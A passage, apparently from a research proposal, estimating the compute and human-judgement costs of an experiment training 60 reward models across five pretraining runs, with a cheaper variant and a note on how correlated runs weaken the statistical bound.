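|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 runs on a trillion tokens each, 200,000 processor hours | $400,000 |
| Comparisons for training | 4 sets of 50,000 | $200,000 |
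| Reward models | 60 models, about 2 processor hours each | $240 |
| Policies | 300 runs, 30,000 processor hours | $60,000 |
| Fresh human judgements | 400 for each of 300 policies | $120,000 |

The total cost is about $780,000. With 400 judgements, a policy's win rate is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If careful judgements cost $10 each instead of $1, the human judgements alone would cost $3.2 million. Best-of-n sampling can replace some of the policy training, and the same candidate replies can be used for all 60 reward models. Coste and colleagues report that generating and scoring 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 processor hours.

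A cheaper version could start from the 15 pretrained checkpoints that Eisenstein and colleagues released, five at each of three sizes, and reuse existing comparisons. It would cost about $180,000 at the assumed prices, mostly for policy training and human judgements. But those models are small and old, so the estimate might not apply to current ones. An even cheaper first step would be to train only the reward models and measure their weights with counterfactual pairs.

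Pretraining is the largest expense, but reducing the number of pretraining runs would also weaken the result most. Suppose none of the 60 reward models causes a decline. If they were independent draws, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a decline is below 5%. But if reward models from the same pretraining run always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only five draws, one per run, and the upper bound rises to 45%. Adding seeds or comparisons would not lower it.
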